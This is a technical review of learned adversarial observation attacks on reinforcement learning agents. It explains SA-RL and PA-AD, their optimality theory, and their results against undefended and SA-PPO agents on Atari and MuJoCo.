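An attacker that plans ahead needs action values that account for its own later attacks, and those values change whenever the attack does. Reinforcement learning algorithms handle this for ordinary agents by alternately improving a policy and re-estimating its values. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues used one of these algorithms, PPO, to train an adversary against a frozen agent. They called the result the "optimal" attack, but most of the literature uses Sun and colleagues' later name, SA-RL.

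### The adversary's decision problem

SA-RL rests on the same merger of frozen policy and environment as the recursion for the worst-case return. If the adversary shows the agent $\hat s$ in state $s$, summing over the actions the agent might take gives the transition probabilities of the merged problem:

$$\hat p(s'|s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a)$$

The adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's. In the lemma that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020, the reward may depend on the next state $s'$, so the formula averages over the actions that could have led there:

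$$\hat R(s,\hat s,s')=-\frac{\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a)\,R(s,a,s')}{\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a)}$$

Suppose an agent shown $\hat s$ takes one action with probability 0.75 and another with probability 0.25. The first leads to $s'$ with probability 0.2 and earns a reward of 1, and the second leads there with probability 0.6 and earns a reward of 5. Since 0.75 × 0.2 and 0.25 × 0.6 both equal 0.15, an arrival in $s'$ is equally likely to come from either action, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the average of 1 and 5, which is −3.

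The lemma enforces the budget by giving the adversary a large negative constant reward $C$ for any observation outside $B(s)$. With a discount factor of 0.99, any $C$ below −199 times the largest absolute reward is enough, because no later gain can offset the penalty.

An optimal adversary exists because the Bellman recursion for the worst-case return is a contraction. If two guesses at this return differ by at most $d$ in every state, then for a fixed $\hat s$ the right-hand sides of the recursion differ by at most $\gamma d$, because the guesses enter only as averages multiplied by $\gamma$. Minimising over $\hat s$ cannot widen that gap. Each application of the recursion therefore shrinks the gap by a factor of $\gamma$, so every starting guess converges to the same function. An adversary that picks a minimising $\hat s$ in every state attains this function from all states, and it needs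 neither randomness nor memory. A minimum exists if $B(s)$ is finite, or if it is a closed box and the policy's output varies continuously with the observation.

All this assumes that the agent's action depends only on the current observation. If the agent has memory, its internal state becomes part of the state in the adversary's problem. For agents with an LSTM, a network that carries information from step to step, Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary an LSTM too.

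The construction also works for attackers with other goals. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces the negated reward with a general function. For example, this function can give the attacker a reward of 1 each time the agent takes the action a target policy would have taken.

### Russo and Proutiere's earlier attack

Russo and Proutiere defined the same decision problem in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019), with perturbed states as the actions and the agent's negated reward as the reward. Zhang and colleagues were therefore wrong when they wrote in 2021 that no existing attack followed such a theoretical framework. Gleave and colleagues used a similar reduction for two-player games in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), but their adversary is an opponent who acts in the environment and does not tamper with the victim's sensors.

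If the attacker knows the policy and the environment's dynamics, it can find the optimal attack exactly by sweeping over the states. Russo and Proutiere did this for a 6-by-6 grid on which the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches one of two corners. The adversary can show the agent a neighbouring cell instead of its true one. The optimal adversary, which plans ahead, keeps the agent walking forever from 27 of the 34 possible starting cells. Of the two one-step attacks, the one that provokes the lowest-value action does so from 26 cells and MinBest from only 10.

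For larger problems, the adversary was trained with DDPG, an algorithm in which one network outputs a single action and another estimates its value. A final layer shrinks any perturbation whose Euclidean length exceeds the budget. On MountainCar, where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, the trained attack with a budget of 0.05 reduced an agent's performance by 49.9% on average, while a gradient attack reduced it by 14.5%. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the reductions were 16.5% and 6.3%. On LunarLander, the trained attack reduced performance by 17.9%, and the gradient attack did not reduce it.

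The 2019 paper also bounds the return lost to any attack. The loss is at most $2D(R+\gamma V)/(1-\gamma)$, where $D$ is the largest total variation distance that a perturbation can cause, $R$ bounds the rewards, and $V$ is the largest absolute value of any state. Since $V$ cannot exceed $R/(1-\gamma)$, the loss is at most $2DR/(1-\gamma)^2$, the form Russo and Proutiere (2021) give in their conference talk of the same title. Andam and colleagues proposed the same constant in 2026 as a correction to Zhang and colleagues' theorem.

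### The SA-RL algorithm

SA-RL trains a network $\nu_\phi$ that reads the true state and outputs a probability distribution over perturbations, with one number for each reading. Training repeats these steps:

1. Sample a perturbation $\Delta$ from $\nu_\phi(\cdot|s)$.
2. Add it to $s$ and clip every coordinate to within $\epsilon$ of its true value. The result is $\hat s$.
3. Show $\hat s$ to the agent and let it choose an action $a$.
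4. Run the environment for one step from the true state $s$ with action $a$, and record the agent's reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
5. Store $(s,\Delta,-r,s')$.
6. After a batch of such steps, update $\phi$ with PPO.

Clipping replaces the penalty $C$. The algorithm stores the unclipped $\Delta$, so PPO treats clipping as part of the environment.

PPO makes a perturbation more likely if the agent then collected less reward than the adversary's value network had predicted. This comparison requires no derivatives of the agent's network or of the simulator. It also includes rewards from later steps, when the adversary is still attacking. The adversary can therefore learn the move that one-step attacks miss in the two-state example, where leaving the agent's preferred action unchanged at first reduces its total reward more.

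The tester does not need the agent's weights, and a misleading gradient or a badly trained critic in the agent cannot weaken the attack. But the adversary has to read the true state, overwrite the observation, see the agent's reward and run the frozen agent for millions of steps. This is easy for a tester with a simulator and much harder for someone attacking a deployed robot. Sun and colleagues report that training one adversary took an average of 1.9 hours on Walker2d (2 million steps) and 4.9 hours on Ant (5 million steps), using GeForce RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. Zhang and colleagues trained 100 to 200 adversaries per agent and reported the strongest.

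Ignoring the policy's weights when they are available can make the adversary weaker. Russo and Proutiere used the gradient of a known policy to guide the adversary's exploration on MountainCar. The agent's return was −103.4 without an attack, −163.2 under an adversary trained with random exploration and −173.6 under one trained with gradient-guided exploration. They add that the improvement depends heavily on the choice of parameters.

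### A trap without a neural network

An agent can fail under attack because its network misreads the input. For example, an invisible change to a Pong image can make the network extract the wrong ball position. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from a weakness in the policy itself, which they isolate in a gridworld. Instead of a network, the agent there uses a table of the best action for every cell, computed exactly by policy iteration. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, while stepping on a trap gives a reward of -1 and the game continues. The adversary can report the agent's position as any of the four cells next to its true one.

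The agent walks to the target when there is no adversary, but an adversary trained on the decision problem above makes it step into a trap repeatedly and never arrive. The paper gives the agent's reward as −∞. This must be the undiscounted total reward, because with the paper's discount factor of 0.9 and a loss of at most 1 per step, the discounted return cannot fall below −10.

The table contains no approximation errors, so a better-trained network would not help. The agent has to act differently in neighbouring cells to avoid traps, and the adversary can make it mistake one cell for its neighbour. A policy that ignored one-cell differences would resist the attack but could no longer steer around the traps. An action certificate would fail in such cells even if its bounds were perfectly tight. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that smoothing the network, as SA-PPO does, does not directly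 address this weakness.

Memory helps the agent in the gridworld. Zhang and colleagues held the adversary fixed and computed a new policy with a planning program for problems with incomplete observations. The resulting controller has eight internal states and collects close to the full reward. A history of observations and moves evidently reveals more about the agent's position than the latest observation alone. However, the program computed the controller against only that adversary, and a new one trained against the controller might still defeat it.

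### Robots that run backwards

Zhang and colleagues then trained adversaries against ordinary PPO agents in MuJoCo. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. Ant is a four-legged robot.

| Robot | Readings | Budget | No attack | MAD | RS | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
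| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |

RS had already removed 93% of the return on HalfCheetah and 95% on Ant. Under RS the robots stop moving, but their returns can fall further because they earn reward for moving forward and lose it for moving backward. Under SA-RL they run in the wrong direction, so their returns are well below zero. A tester who had used only RS could easily have taken zero for the worst possible result.

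The difference in planning probably explains this. A robot needs a coordinated series of torques to run backwards, so the adversary has to mislead it in a consistent way over many steps. The action values in RS assume true observations from the next step on, so RS never evaluates a sustained backward run.

SA-RL's advantage over RS is smaller on Hopper and Walker2d. The episode ends when the robot falls, and the robot keeps the reward it has already collected, which limits how negative the return can be. On Walker2d the difference of 250 points is only about twice its standard error. The search also favoured SA-RL, since Zhang and colleagues chose the lowest result from 100 to 200 adversaries for SA-RL but from only 30 trained value functions for RS.

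Memory was very useful in the gridworld, but it gave ordinary agents little protection here. Under attack, the reward of a PPO agent with an LSTM fell from 5,609 to −886 on HalfCheetah and from 5,696 to −513 on Ant. These agents had trained only on true observations, so their training never rewarded using memory to counter false ones.

### Why SA-RL fails on Atari images

The adversary has to output one number for every number in the agent's observation, which means 11 for Hopper and 111 for Ant, but 28,224 for the usual Atari agent. Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL adversaries against undefended DQN agents for 5 million frames each and averaged the scores over 1,000 episodes.

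| Game | Budget | No attack | Random noise | MinBest | SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | −10 | 20 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 53 | 94 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 12 | 34 |
| Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 819 | 1,693 |
| Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 30 | 202 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 3,820 | 8,152 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 17,012 | 43,615 |

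SA-RL did about as much damage as random noise. The simple MinBest attack did far more damage within the same budget, so the agents were not robust and the SA-RL adversaries had failed to learn.

The linear function behind FGSM also shows why learning an adversary is so hard. With $n$ readings and weights of equal size $w$, the best perturbation shifts the output by $\epsilon n w$. If each reading moves in a random direction, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is only $\epsilon\sqrt{n}\,w$. The best perturbation is therefore $\sqrt n$ times as effective as a random one, or about 3 times for Hopper, 11 times for Ant and 168 times for the Atari agent. An untrained SA-RL adversary perturbs at random and can only learn from differences in the return. On Atari its early perturbations have less than 1% of the possible effect and will rarely change the agent's action, so PPO or any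 similar algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. A gradient attack avoids this problem because a single gradient gives the right direction for every pixel. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also notes that earlier learned attacks can be inefficient when observations have many dimensions.

Russo and Proutiere avoided the problem on Pong by limiting the adversary's choices. Their program located the ball and the two paddles and described the image with four numbers, and the adversary could shift one of these numbers by one pixel. After 500 episodes of training, the adversary reduced an agent's score from the maximum to nearly the minimum. As Sun and colleagues point out, such features require expert knowledge that is hard to obtain for many real tasks. The perturbations also differ from the usual ones, because moving a bright paddle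 by one pixel changes a few pixels by far more than a budget of 1/255 per pixel allows. The result therefore does not contradict certificates for that budget.

SA-RL can also fall well short of the strongest attack when the observation is small. In Sun and colleagues' test on MountainCar, which has just two readings, SA-RL lowered a DQN agent's return only to −128. The lowest possible return is −200, and another learned attack reached −199.45 with the same number of training steps. The agent loses 1 point per step until it escapes the valley, so every perturbation earns the adversary the same immediate reward. The adversary can learn which perturbations helped only when the car escapes late or not at all.

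### An optimal formulation and an approximate solution

Unlike the one-step objectives, SA-RL has an optimal formulation in Sun and colleagues' sense. But solving it with PPO may not produce an optimal adversary, because the network has limited size and trains for a limited number of steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore put "optimal" in quotation marks.

If RS does more damage than SA-RL, the network SA-RL trained is not optimal. On Walker2d, for example, the PPO agent with an LSTM earned 2,785 without an attack, 1,523 under SA-RL and 1,259 under RS. The evidence is more favourable on CartPole, which has four readings. SA-RL and a second learned attack converged to the same return there, which suggests that both found the optimum, although both could also have stopped short of it.

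Discounting adds a smaller mismatch. The adversary's problem uses discounted rewards, while the tables report the undiscounted total over an episode, so even an exact solution might not give the lowest possible total.

Up to sampling error, the result on Ant proves that the worst-case return is −872 or lower, but not how much lower. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that "the strongest adversary determines the true robustness of an agent", since they mean the strongest of the hundreds they trained.

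## Splitting the attack into a director and an actor (PA-AD)

An SA-RL adversary has to learn a separate number for every input of the agent's network, and on Atari images it learned almost nothing. Sun and colleagues' attack, Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), still plans ahead but has a much smaller learning problem. It trains a network to choose how the agent's behaviour should change at each step, then uses an ordinary gradient method to look for pixel changes that cause that behaviour.

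### Observation attacks as changes of policy

When an adversary $\nu$ shows the agent $\nu(s)$ in state $s$, the agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot|\nu(s))$. To an onlooker who sees only the true states and the actions, this looks like an undisturbed agent with a different policy:

$$\pi_\nu(a|s)=\pi(a|\nu(s))$$

The budget limits which policies an adversary can produce in this way. In state $s$ it can produce the action distributions

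$$\Pi_\epsilon(s)=\{\pi(\cdot|\hat s):\hat s\in B(s)\}$$

The reachable policy set contains every policy whose action distribution in each state $s$ is in $\Pi_\epsilon(s)$. The choices in different states are independent because the budget applies to each step separately. Finding the worst-case return therefore means finding the reachable policy with the lowest return.

The agent's network and the budget determine which policies are reachable, but a policy's return depends only on the environment. SA-RL has to learn about both at once. Searching over action distributions also makes the search smaller, because an Atari game has at most 18 actions, so each distribution has at most 18 numbers regardless of the image's size.

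### Why an optimal attack lies on the outermost boundary

With three actions, the possible action distributions form a triangle. Each corner is one action taken with certainty, and each point inside is a mixture. The agent's own distribution in some state is one point, say (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and the reachable distributions form a patch that contains it. On a ray drawn from the agent's point in any direction, the last point of the patch belongs to the outermost boundary. If the patch has a dent, the ray may leave and re-enter it, and only the final exit is on the outermost boundary.

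In symbols, a reachable policy $\pi'$ lies on the outermost boundary if there is no state $s$ and no $\theta>0$ for which

$$\pi'(\cdot|s)+\theta\big(\pi'(\cdot|s)-\pi(\cdot|s)\big)\in\Pi_\epsilon(s)$$

Sun and colleagues proved that this boundary always contains an optimal attack. Suppose an adversary has changed the agent's action probabilities in one state from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and could shift another 0.1 from the first action to the third to reach (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). If the first shift lowered the return, the second lowers it further. If the first shift raised the return, the adversary should undo it. If the first shift had no effect, neither does the second. At least one of the two ends is therefore always as good for the adversary as the halfway point, or better.

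This argument requires that the return only rise or only fall along the line. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Taïga and colleagues, 2019) proves this for policy changes in a single state. The values of all states then rise together or fall together, so an adversary never has to accept a higher return from one starting state to get a lower return from another.

The value need not change in proportion to the policy. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or leave for a reward of 1. If it leaves with probability $\mu$ at each step, its value is $\mu/(1-\gamma(1-\mu))$. With $\gamma=0.9$, a policy halfway between always staying and always leaving earns 0.91 of the maximum. The value never falls as $\mu$ increases. But when the policy changes in several states at once, the value can switch between rising and falling, so the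 proof changes the policy one state at a time.

The earlier two-state example shows how much this saves. With a shift of 0.5, the adversary could set the probability of $a_1$ anywhere from 0.3 to 1 in $s_1$ and from 0.4 to 1 in $s_2$. With two actions there are only two directions in each state, so the outermost boundary has just four policies:

| Probability of $a_1$ in $s_1$ | Probability of $a_1$ in $s_2$ | Return |
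|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 |

The optimal attack is the third. The one-step attacks also push as far as they can and end on the boundary, at the first policy, but they push in the wrong direction in $s_1$. Since the attacker should always push all the way, it only has to learn which direction to push in each state.

### The director's problem and the actor's problem

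PA-AD gives the choice of direction to a trained network, the director. It reads the true state and outputs a vector $d$ with one number between −1 and 1 for each action. The numbers sum to zero, because probability added to one action has to come from others. A second component, the actor, then looks for the allowed observation that moves the agent's distribution as far as possible in exactly that direction:

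$$g(d,s)=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\pi(\cdot|\hat s)-\pi(\cdot|s)\|$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \big(\pi(\cdot|\hat s)-\pi(\cdot|s)\big)^\top d=\|\pi(\cdot|\hat s)-\pi(\cdot|s)\|\,\|d\|$$

The constraint says that the change in the distribution is parallel to $d$.

The name "actor" is confusing because in actor-critic learning, the actor is the policy network under training. PA-AD's actor has no weights to train and takes gradient steps on the observation, as PGD does. Sun and colleagues also trained the director with actor-critic algorithms, so the director contains an "actor" in the usual sense.

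From the director's side, the actor, the agent and the game together form the environment. Its transition probabilities and rewards are

$$\hat P(s'|s,d)=\sum_a\pi(a|g(d,s))\,P(s'|s,a)$$

$$\hat R(s,d)=-\sum_a\pi(a|g(d,s))\,R(s,a)$$

These are the formulas of SA-RL's decision problem with $g(d,s)$ in place of a freely chosen observation.

Sometimes the attacker does best by not perturbing the observation. Suppose an agent takes a good action with probability 0.8 and every allowed perturbation would raise that probability. The definition of the outermost boundary, read literally, excludes the agent's own distribution, so the theorem as printed misses this case. The actor's formula covers it, because if the director picks a direction in which the agent's distribution cannot move, only an observation that leaves the distribution unchanged satisfies the constraint, and the actor returns that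 observation.

A deterministic agent, such as a DQN agent during a test, always takes its top-rated action, so directions between actions have no use. The director simply picks a target action $\hat a$, and the actor maximises its lead over the runner-up:

$$g_D(\hat a,s)=\arg\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\Big(\pi(\hat a|\hat s)-\max_{a\neq\hat a}\pi(a|\hat s)\Big)$$

For a DQN agent, $\pi$ here is the softmax of the Q-values. If the maximum is positive, the agent takes the target action. In continuous control, the target is a vector of torques, and the actor minimises the distance $\|\pi(\hat s)-\hat a\|$. When the agent draws its torques from a Gaussian, the actor can use the mean as $\pi(\hat s)$. Another variant minimises the KL divergence between the agent's whole distribution and a narrow Gaussian around the target.

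### One step of the attack

Suppose a DQN agent is playing Pong, and the ball is heading for the top of the screen, so the agent would normally move its paddle up. The director reads the true image and samples a target action, say "down". The actor computes the gradient of the lead of "down" over the other actions with respect to the 28,224 pixel values, and changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. The agent receives this image and picks the action with the highest Q-value, which is "down" if the actor has succeeded. The game continues from the true state. The director stores the true state, its target, the negative of the agent's reward and the next true state, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the director from these records.

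The record contains the target and not the perturbation. The learning algorithm therefore has to work out only which of six actions hurts the agent in which situation. (Sun and colleagues' pseudocode takes the sign of the perturbation at this point, but only the sign of the gradient makes sense.)

The agent may not take the target action. If no allowed perturbation can produce that action, the agent takes a different one, and the director learns from the resulting reward. Over many episodes, the director increasingly chooses targets that are both damaging and achievable.

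Two other attacks train the harmful policy separately. Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, first trained a policy on the attacker's reward, then perturbed Pong images to induce it in a DQN agent that was still learning. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* applies the idea to an agent that has already been trained. It first trains a "deceptive" policy to collect as little reward as possible, then perturbs the observations so that the agent imitates this policy as closely as the perturbation budget allows. The deceptive policy's training ignores what the agent can be made to do, and the paper claims an advantage only under "an appropriate noise level".

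The two-state example shows why the level matters. The worst possible policy goes to $s_2$ and takes the action worth −10 there. With a shift of 0.5, imitating this policy gives the true worst case of −2. With a shift of 0.2, the adversary can still steer the agent to $s_2$ with certainty, but the return from there is 4. The one-step attacks lower the return further, to 3.2. A PA-AD director trains with the real agent and the real budget, so it can learn to make the agent leave early at this budget.

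### What the optimality theorem assumes

Sun and colleagues proved that an optimal director and the actor together form an optimal adversary for any finite environment, any fixed policy and any budget. PA-AD thus has an optimal formulation, like SA-RL and unlike the one-step attacks.

For a deterministic agent, the director can reproduce an optimal adversary state by state. If the optimal adversary makes the agent take action $a$ in state $s$, at least one allowed observation puts $a$ ahead of all other actions. When the director picks $a$ as its target, the actor finds the observation that gives $a$ the largest lead. This lead must be positive, so the agent takes $a$. For a stochastic agent, the proof relies on the boundary theorem. The director outputs the direction from the agent's distribution to the optimal one, and the actor moves the distribution to the outermost reachable point in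 that direction, which is the optimal distribution.

Both proofs require the actor to solve its problem exactly, over a whole box of observations and through a neural network, and the director to be fully trained. Neither condition holds in practice. For undefended Atari agents, Sun and colleagues' actor takes a single FGSM step, which is exact only where the network is linear. For defended agents, they used 30 steps of PGD. *SAJA* (2025), a study of attacks on teams of agents, also pairs the director with a PGD solver in its version of PA-AD.

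The director can partly compensate for a weak actor because it trains with that same actor. It learns to lower the agent's return using the perturbations the actor actually finds, and it can avoid targets that a single gradient step fails to reach. Even with a weak actor, the measured return is still a valid upper bound on the worst-case return.

Stochastic agents require a second concession. The condition that the change be exactly parallel to $d$ is hard to enforce, so the actor maximises a sum instead:

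$$J(\hat s)=\|\pi(\cdot|\hat s)-\pi(\cdot|s)\|+\lambda\cos\big(\pi(\cdot|\hat s)-\pi(\cdot|s),\,d\big)$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the change and the chosen direction, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of direction relative to distance. With $\lambda=1$, a change of length 0.5 with a cosine of 0.6 scores 1.1, and a change of length 0.05 in exactly the chosen direction scores 1.05. The relaxed actor picks the first, even though it violates the original constraint. As with MAD, the search has to start slightly away from the true observation, but the pseudocode gives no method for this.

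Sun and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 5 and found little effect. The agent's score stayed between −18 and −20 on Pong and between 14 and 21 on Boxing. On Ant, the return stayed between −2,239 and −2,597. It is not quite clear what the Ant test varied, because they also say their MuJoCo experiments used the actor for deterministic agents, which has no $\lambda$.

They also checked the formulation on a made-up environment with two states and three actions, where the attacker could shift the policy directly within a radius of 0.2 in one state. PA-AD found the lowest value, while MinBest, MAD and the attack that raises the probability of the worst action all missed it. No attack had to search for an observation, so the experiment tests the choice of direction but not the gradient solver.

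They defend the shortcuts mainly by arguing that reinforcement learning itself is the larger source of error. SA-RL's objective needs no relaxation, but an exact objective is of little help if its search space is too large for the learning algorithm.

### How much smaller the search is

| Agent | Numbers SA-RL must output | What the director must output |
|---|---|---|
| Pong, deterministic | 28,224 | one of 6 actions |
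| Atari game with all 18 actions, stochastic | 28,224 | a direction with 18 numbers, 17 of them free |
| Ant | 111 | 8 torques |
| Walker2d or HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 torques |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 torques |

Even if SA-RL could only raise or lower each pixel by the full budget, it would have $2^{28224}$ perturbations to choose from at every step. On Pong, PA-AD's actor reduces these to six, one for each target action.

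In the first episode, PA-AD's untrained director picks targets at random, but the actor still uses the full budget to push the agent towards each one, whereas an untrained SA-RL adversary only adds noise. On Ant, the agent's return under PA-AD was already far below normal when training began. Sun and colleagues say this is because PA-AD starts out much like MAD.

A smaller output also means a smaller network. Training a PA-AD adversary took 1.46 hours on Walker2d and 3.76 hours on Ant. That is about a quarter less time than SA-RL took for the same number of steps, even though PA-AD's actor computes a gradient at every step. The advantage would shrink or reverse for an agent with few readings and many actions.

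### Results on undefended Atari agents

Sun and colleagues attacked seven DQN agents, which act deterministically, and six agents trained with A2C, which sample their actions. They trained the SA-RL and PA-AD adversaries for the same number of frames. The table shows average scores over 1,000 episodes, and its fourth column gives the lowest score under any of the one-step attacks they ran.

| Agent and game | Budget | No attack | Best one-step attack | SA-RL | PA-AD |
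|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| DQN, Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| DQN, RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| DQN, Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| DQN, Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |
| DQN, Alien | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 775 | 1,693 | 256 |
| DQN, Tutankham | 0.00075 | 227 | 26 | 202 | 0 |
| A2C, Breakout | 0.0005 | 356 | 74 | 353 | 44 |
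| A2C, Seaquest | 0.005 | 1,752 | 46 | 1,752 | 4 |
| A2C, Pong | 0.0005 | 20 | −11 | 20 | −13 |
| A2C, Alien | 0.001 | 1,615 | 940 | 1,661 | 507 |
| A2C, Tutankham | 0.001 | 258 | 134 | 260 | 71 |
| A2C, RoadRunner | 0.002 | 34,367 | 5,410 | 36,550 | 2,773 |

PA-AD produces the lowest score in all 13 rows, though its lead on Seaquest with DQN is within sampling error. The DQN agents for Pong, RoadRunner and Tutankham fell to the lowest possible score. No adversary could lower it further, so the worst-case return for these agents and budgets is known without a proof.

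The Pong budget of 0.0002 is about a twentieth of one brightness level. Zhang and colleagues' PGD attack had also lowered a DQN agent's score from 21 to −21, but with a budget of one full level (1/255). The two agents differ, so this comparison only roughly measures what planning gains.

PA-AD's advantage here comes from choosing better targets, not from searching the box more thoroughly. Its actor took one gradient step per observation, while most of the one-step attacks took ten. The A2C results also support Sun and colleagues' view of the relaxed objective, since PA-AD used it against these agents and still did far more damage than SA-RL, which used no relaxation.

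To see why such a small change gives an attacker so much control, Sun and colleagues compared a DQN agent for Pong with an image classifier of similar design. For each input, they picked a wrong output at random and ran 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.005 to produce it. This succeeded every time against the DQN agent and 15% of the time against the classifier. They attribute the difference to training, because a classifier's training pushes the score of the right label well above the others, whereas DQN training only fits the value of each action, and these values can lie close together. If the actor can produce any action, the director's task is the original game with the reward reversed, which is not hard to learn in Pong.

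### Results on MountainCar and the MuJoCo robots

PA-AD reached −199.45 on MountainCar, where SA-RL stopped at −128. The floor is −200, so PA-AD was almost optimal. The car has only three actions and must rock back and forth in a coordinated way to escape. Random targets probably disrupt that rhythm often enough to give the director long, failed episodes early in training. SA-RL's random shifts of the two readings may seldom change the action.

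On the MuJoCo robots, Sun and colleagues attacked the same ordinary PPO agents as Zhang and colleagues, with the same budgets.

| Robot | No attack | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The largest gain is on Ant, which has by far the most readings. SA-RL had already made this robot run backwards, and PA-AD roughly tripled the loss. The SA-RL adversary on Ant, though called "optimal", was therefore at least 1,700 points short of the optimum.

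On HalfCheetah, SA-RL was the stronger attack by about 300 points. That difference is more than five times its standard error, so chance in the 50 test episodes does not explain it. The PA-AD adversary missed the optimum, and the abstract's statement that PA-AD "universally outperforms" earlier attacks is wrong for this robot. HalfCheetah has only 17 readings, so SA-RL's search space is manageable and PA-AD has less to gain from a smaller one. The selection also favoured SA-RL, because its figures come from the strongest of 100 to 200 adversaries and PA-AD's come from the strongest of 50. This makes PA-AD's lead on the other three robots more convincing. PA-AD also depends less on well-chosen training settings.

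Sun and colleagues give slightly different numbers on their project page, 171 for Hopper and 813 for Walker2d. These differences are within the sampling error of 50 episodes.

### The need for the agent's weights

PA-AD needs white-box access because the actor computes gradients through the agent's network. People testing their own agents already have this access, which is why Sun and colleagues argue that the attack is more useful to defenders than to attackers. But because PA-AD relies on gradients, uninformative gradients can make the agent look more robust than it is. The one-step attacks share this weakness, and SA-RL avoids it.

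Sun and colleagues suggest that an attacker without the victim's weights could run PA-AD on a substitute agent, since Huang and colleagues had found that perturbations carry over between policies. They did not test this, and their theorem would not cover it, because the actor would be solving its problem for the substitute's network instead of the victim's.

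## Robust locomotion agents under learned adversaries

Ordinary PPO agents have no defence, and learned adversaries can make them run backwards. SA-PPO agents are harder to attack because their training penalises changes in action under perturbation. Zhang and colleagues attacked convex SA-PPO agents on four robots in 2021, and Sun and colleagues then ran PA-AD on the same agents.

Training runs with identical settings can produce very different agents. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained 21 agents per robot, ranked them by their lowest return under random noise and three one-step attacks, and kept the median one. From the penalty weights they tried, which ranged from one millionth to 1, they chose the one whose median agent did best under attack. The table describes a typical agent from a well-tuned method, and each return is an average over 50 episodes.

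| Robot | Budget | No attack | MAD | RS | SA-RL | PA-AD | Return lost to PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,705 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 | 77% |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,487 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 | 77% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 3,632 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 | 31% |
| Ant | 0.15 | 4,292 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 | 130% |

The agents collapsed on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. The HalfCheetah agent kept more than two thirds of its return, although its return without an attack was already lower than the 7,117 that an ordinary PPO agent earns. On Hopper, the learned adversaries added little, because RS had already removed 2,575 of the 2,849 points that PA-AD removed and so had shown that the agent was fragile. The collapses on Walker2d and Ant were more surprising, because RS had removed only 15% and 21% of the return.

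The adversary has a larger budget on Ant than on Walker2d, which may explain part of the difference between these two rows. On Ant it can move 111 readings by up to 0.15 each, for a combined Euclidean length of about 1.6, compared with 0.2 on Walker2d.

Weaker attacks made the agents look much more robust. The Ant agent earned 4,986 under random noise and 4,805 under the critic attack, both more than it earned without any attack. An adversary can always leave the observation unchanged, so an attack that raises the return is worse than no attack. On Hopper, MAD was hardly more damaging than random noise, under which the agent earned 2,710. Zhang and colleagues also ran the Snooping attack, which trains an imitation of the agent and computes MAD perturbations on the imitation. Under this attack, the agents earned 2,509 on Hopper and 3,928 on Walker2d, and the HalfCheetah agent lost almost nothing.

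The Walker2d row probably makes the older attacks look weaker than they were. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues reported a convex SA-PPO agent with the same clean return of 4,487 and the same standard deviation of 61. Its return fell to 2,168 under RS and to 2,076 under RS and MAD combined. It looks like the same agent, but its return under random noise was 4,475 in 2020 and 4,867 in 2021, so something in the agent or the test must have changed. If it was the same agent, a one-step attack had removed 54% of its return before anyone trained an adversary against it, and the SA-RL adversary of 2021 left it with over 800 points more than that attack did. Planning would then explain only the further drop from 2,076 to 1,042.

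### PA-AD's lead over SA-RL

PA-AD's advantage over SA-RL was larger against SA-PPO agents than against ordinary ones in every environment except Hopper, where it shrank. The advantage grew from about 1,700 to 3,800 points on Ant and from about 280 to 1,870 on Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, SA-RL was the stronger attack against the ordinary agent, but PA-AD was stronger by 516 points against SA-PPO.

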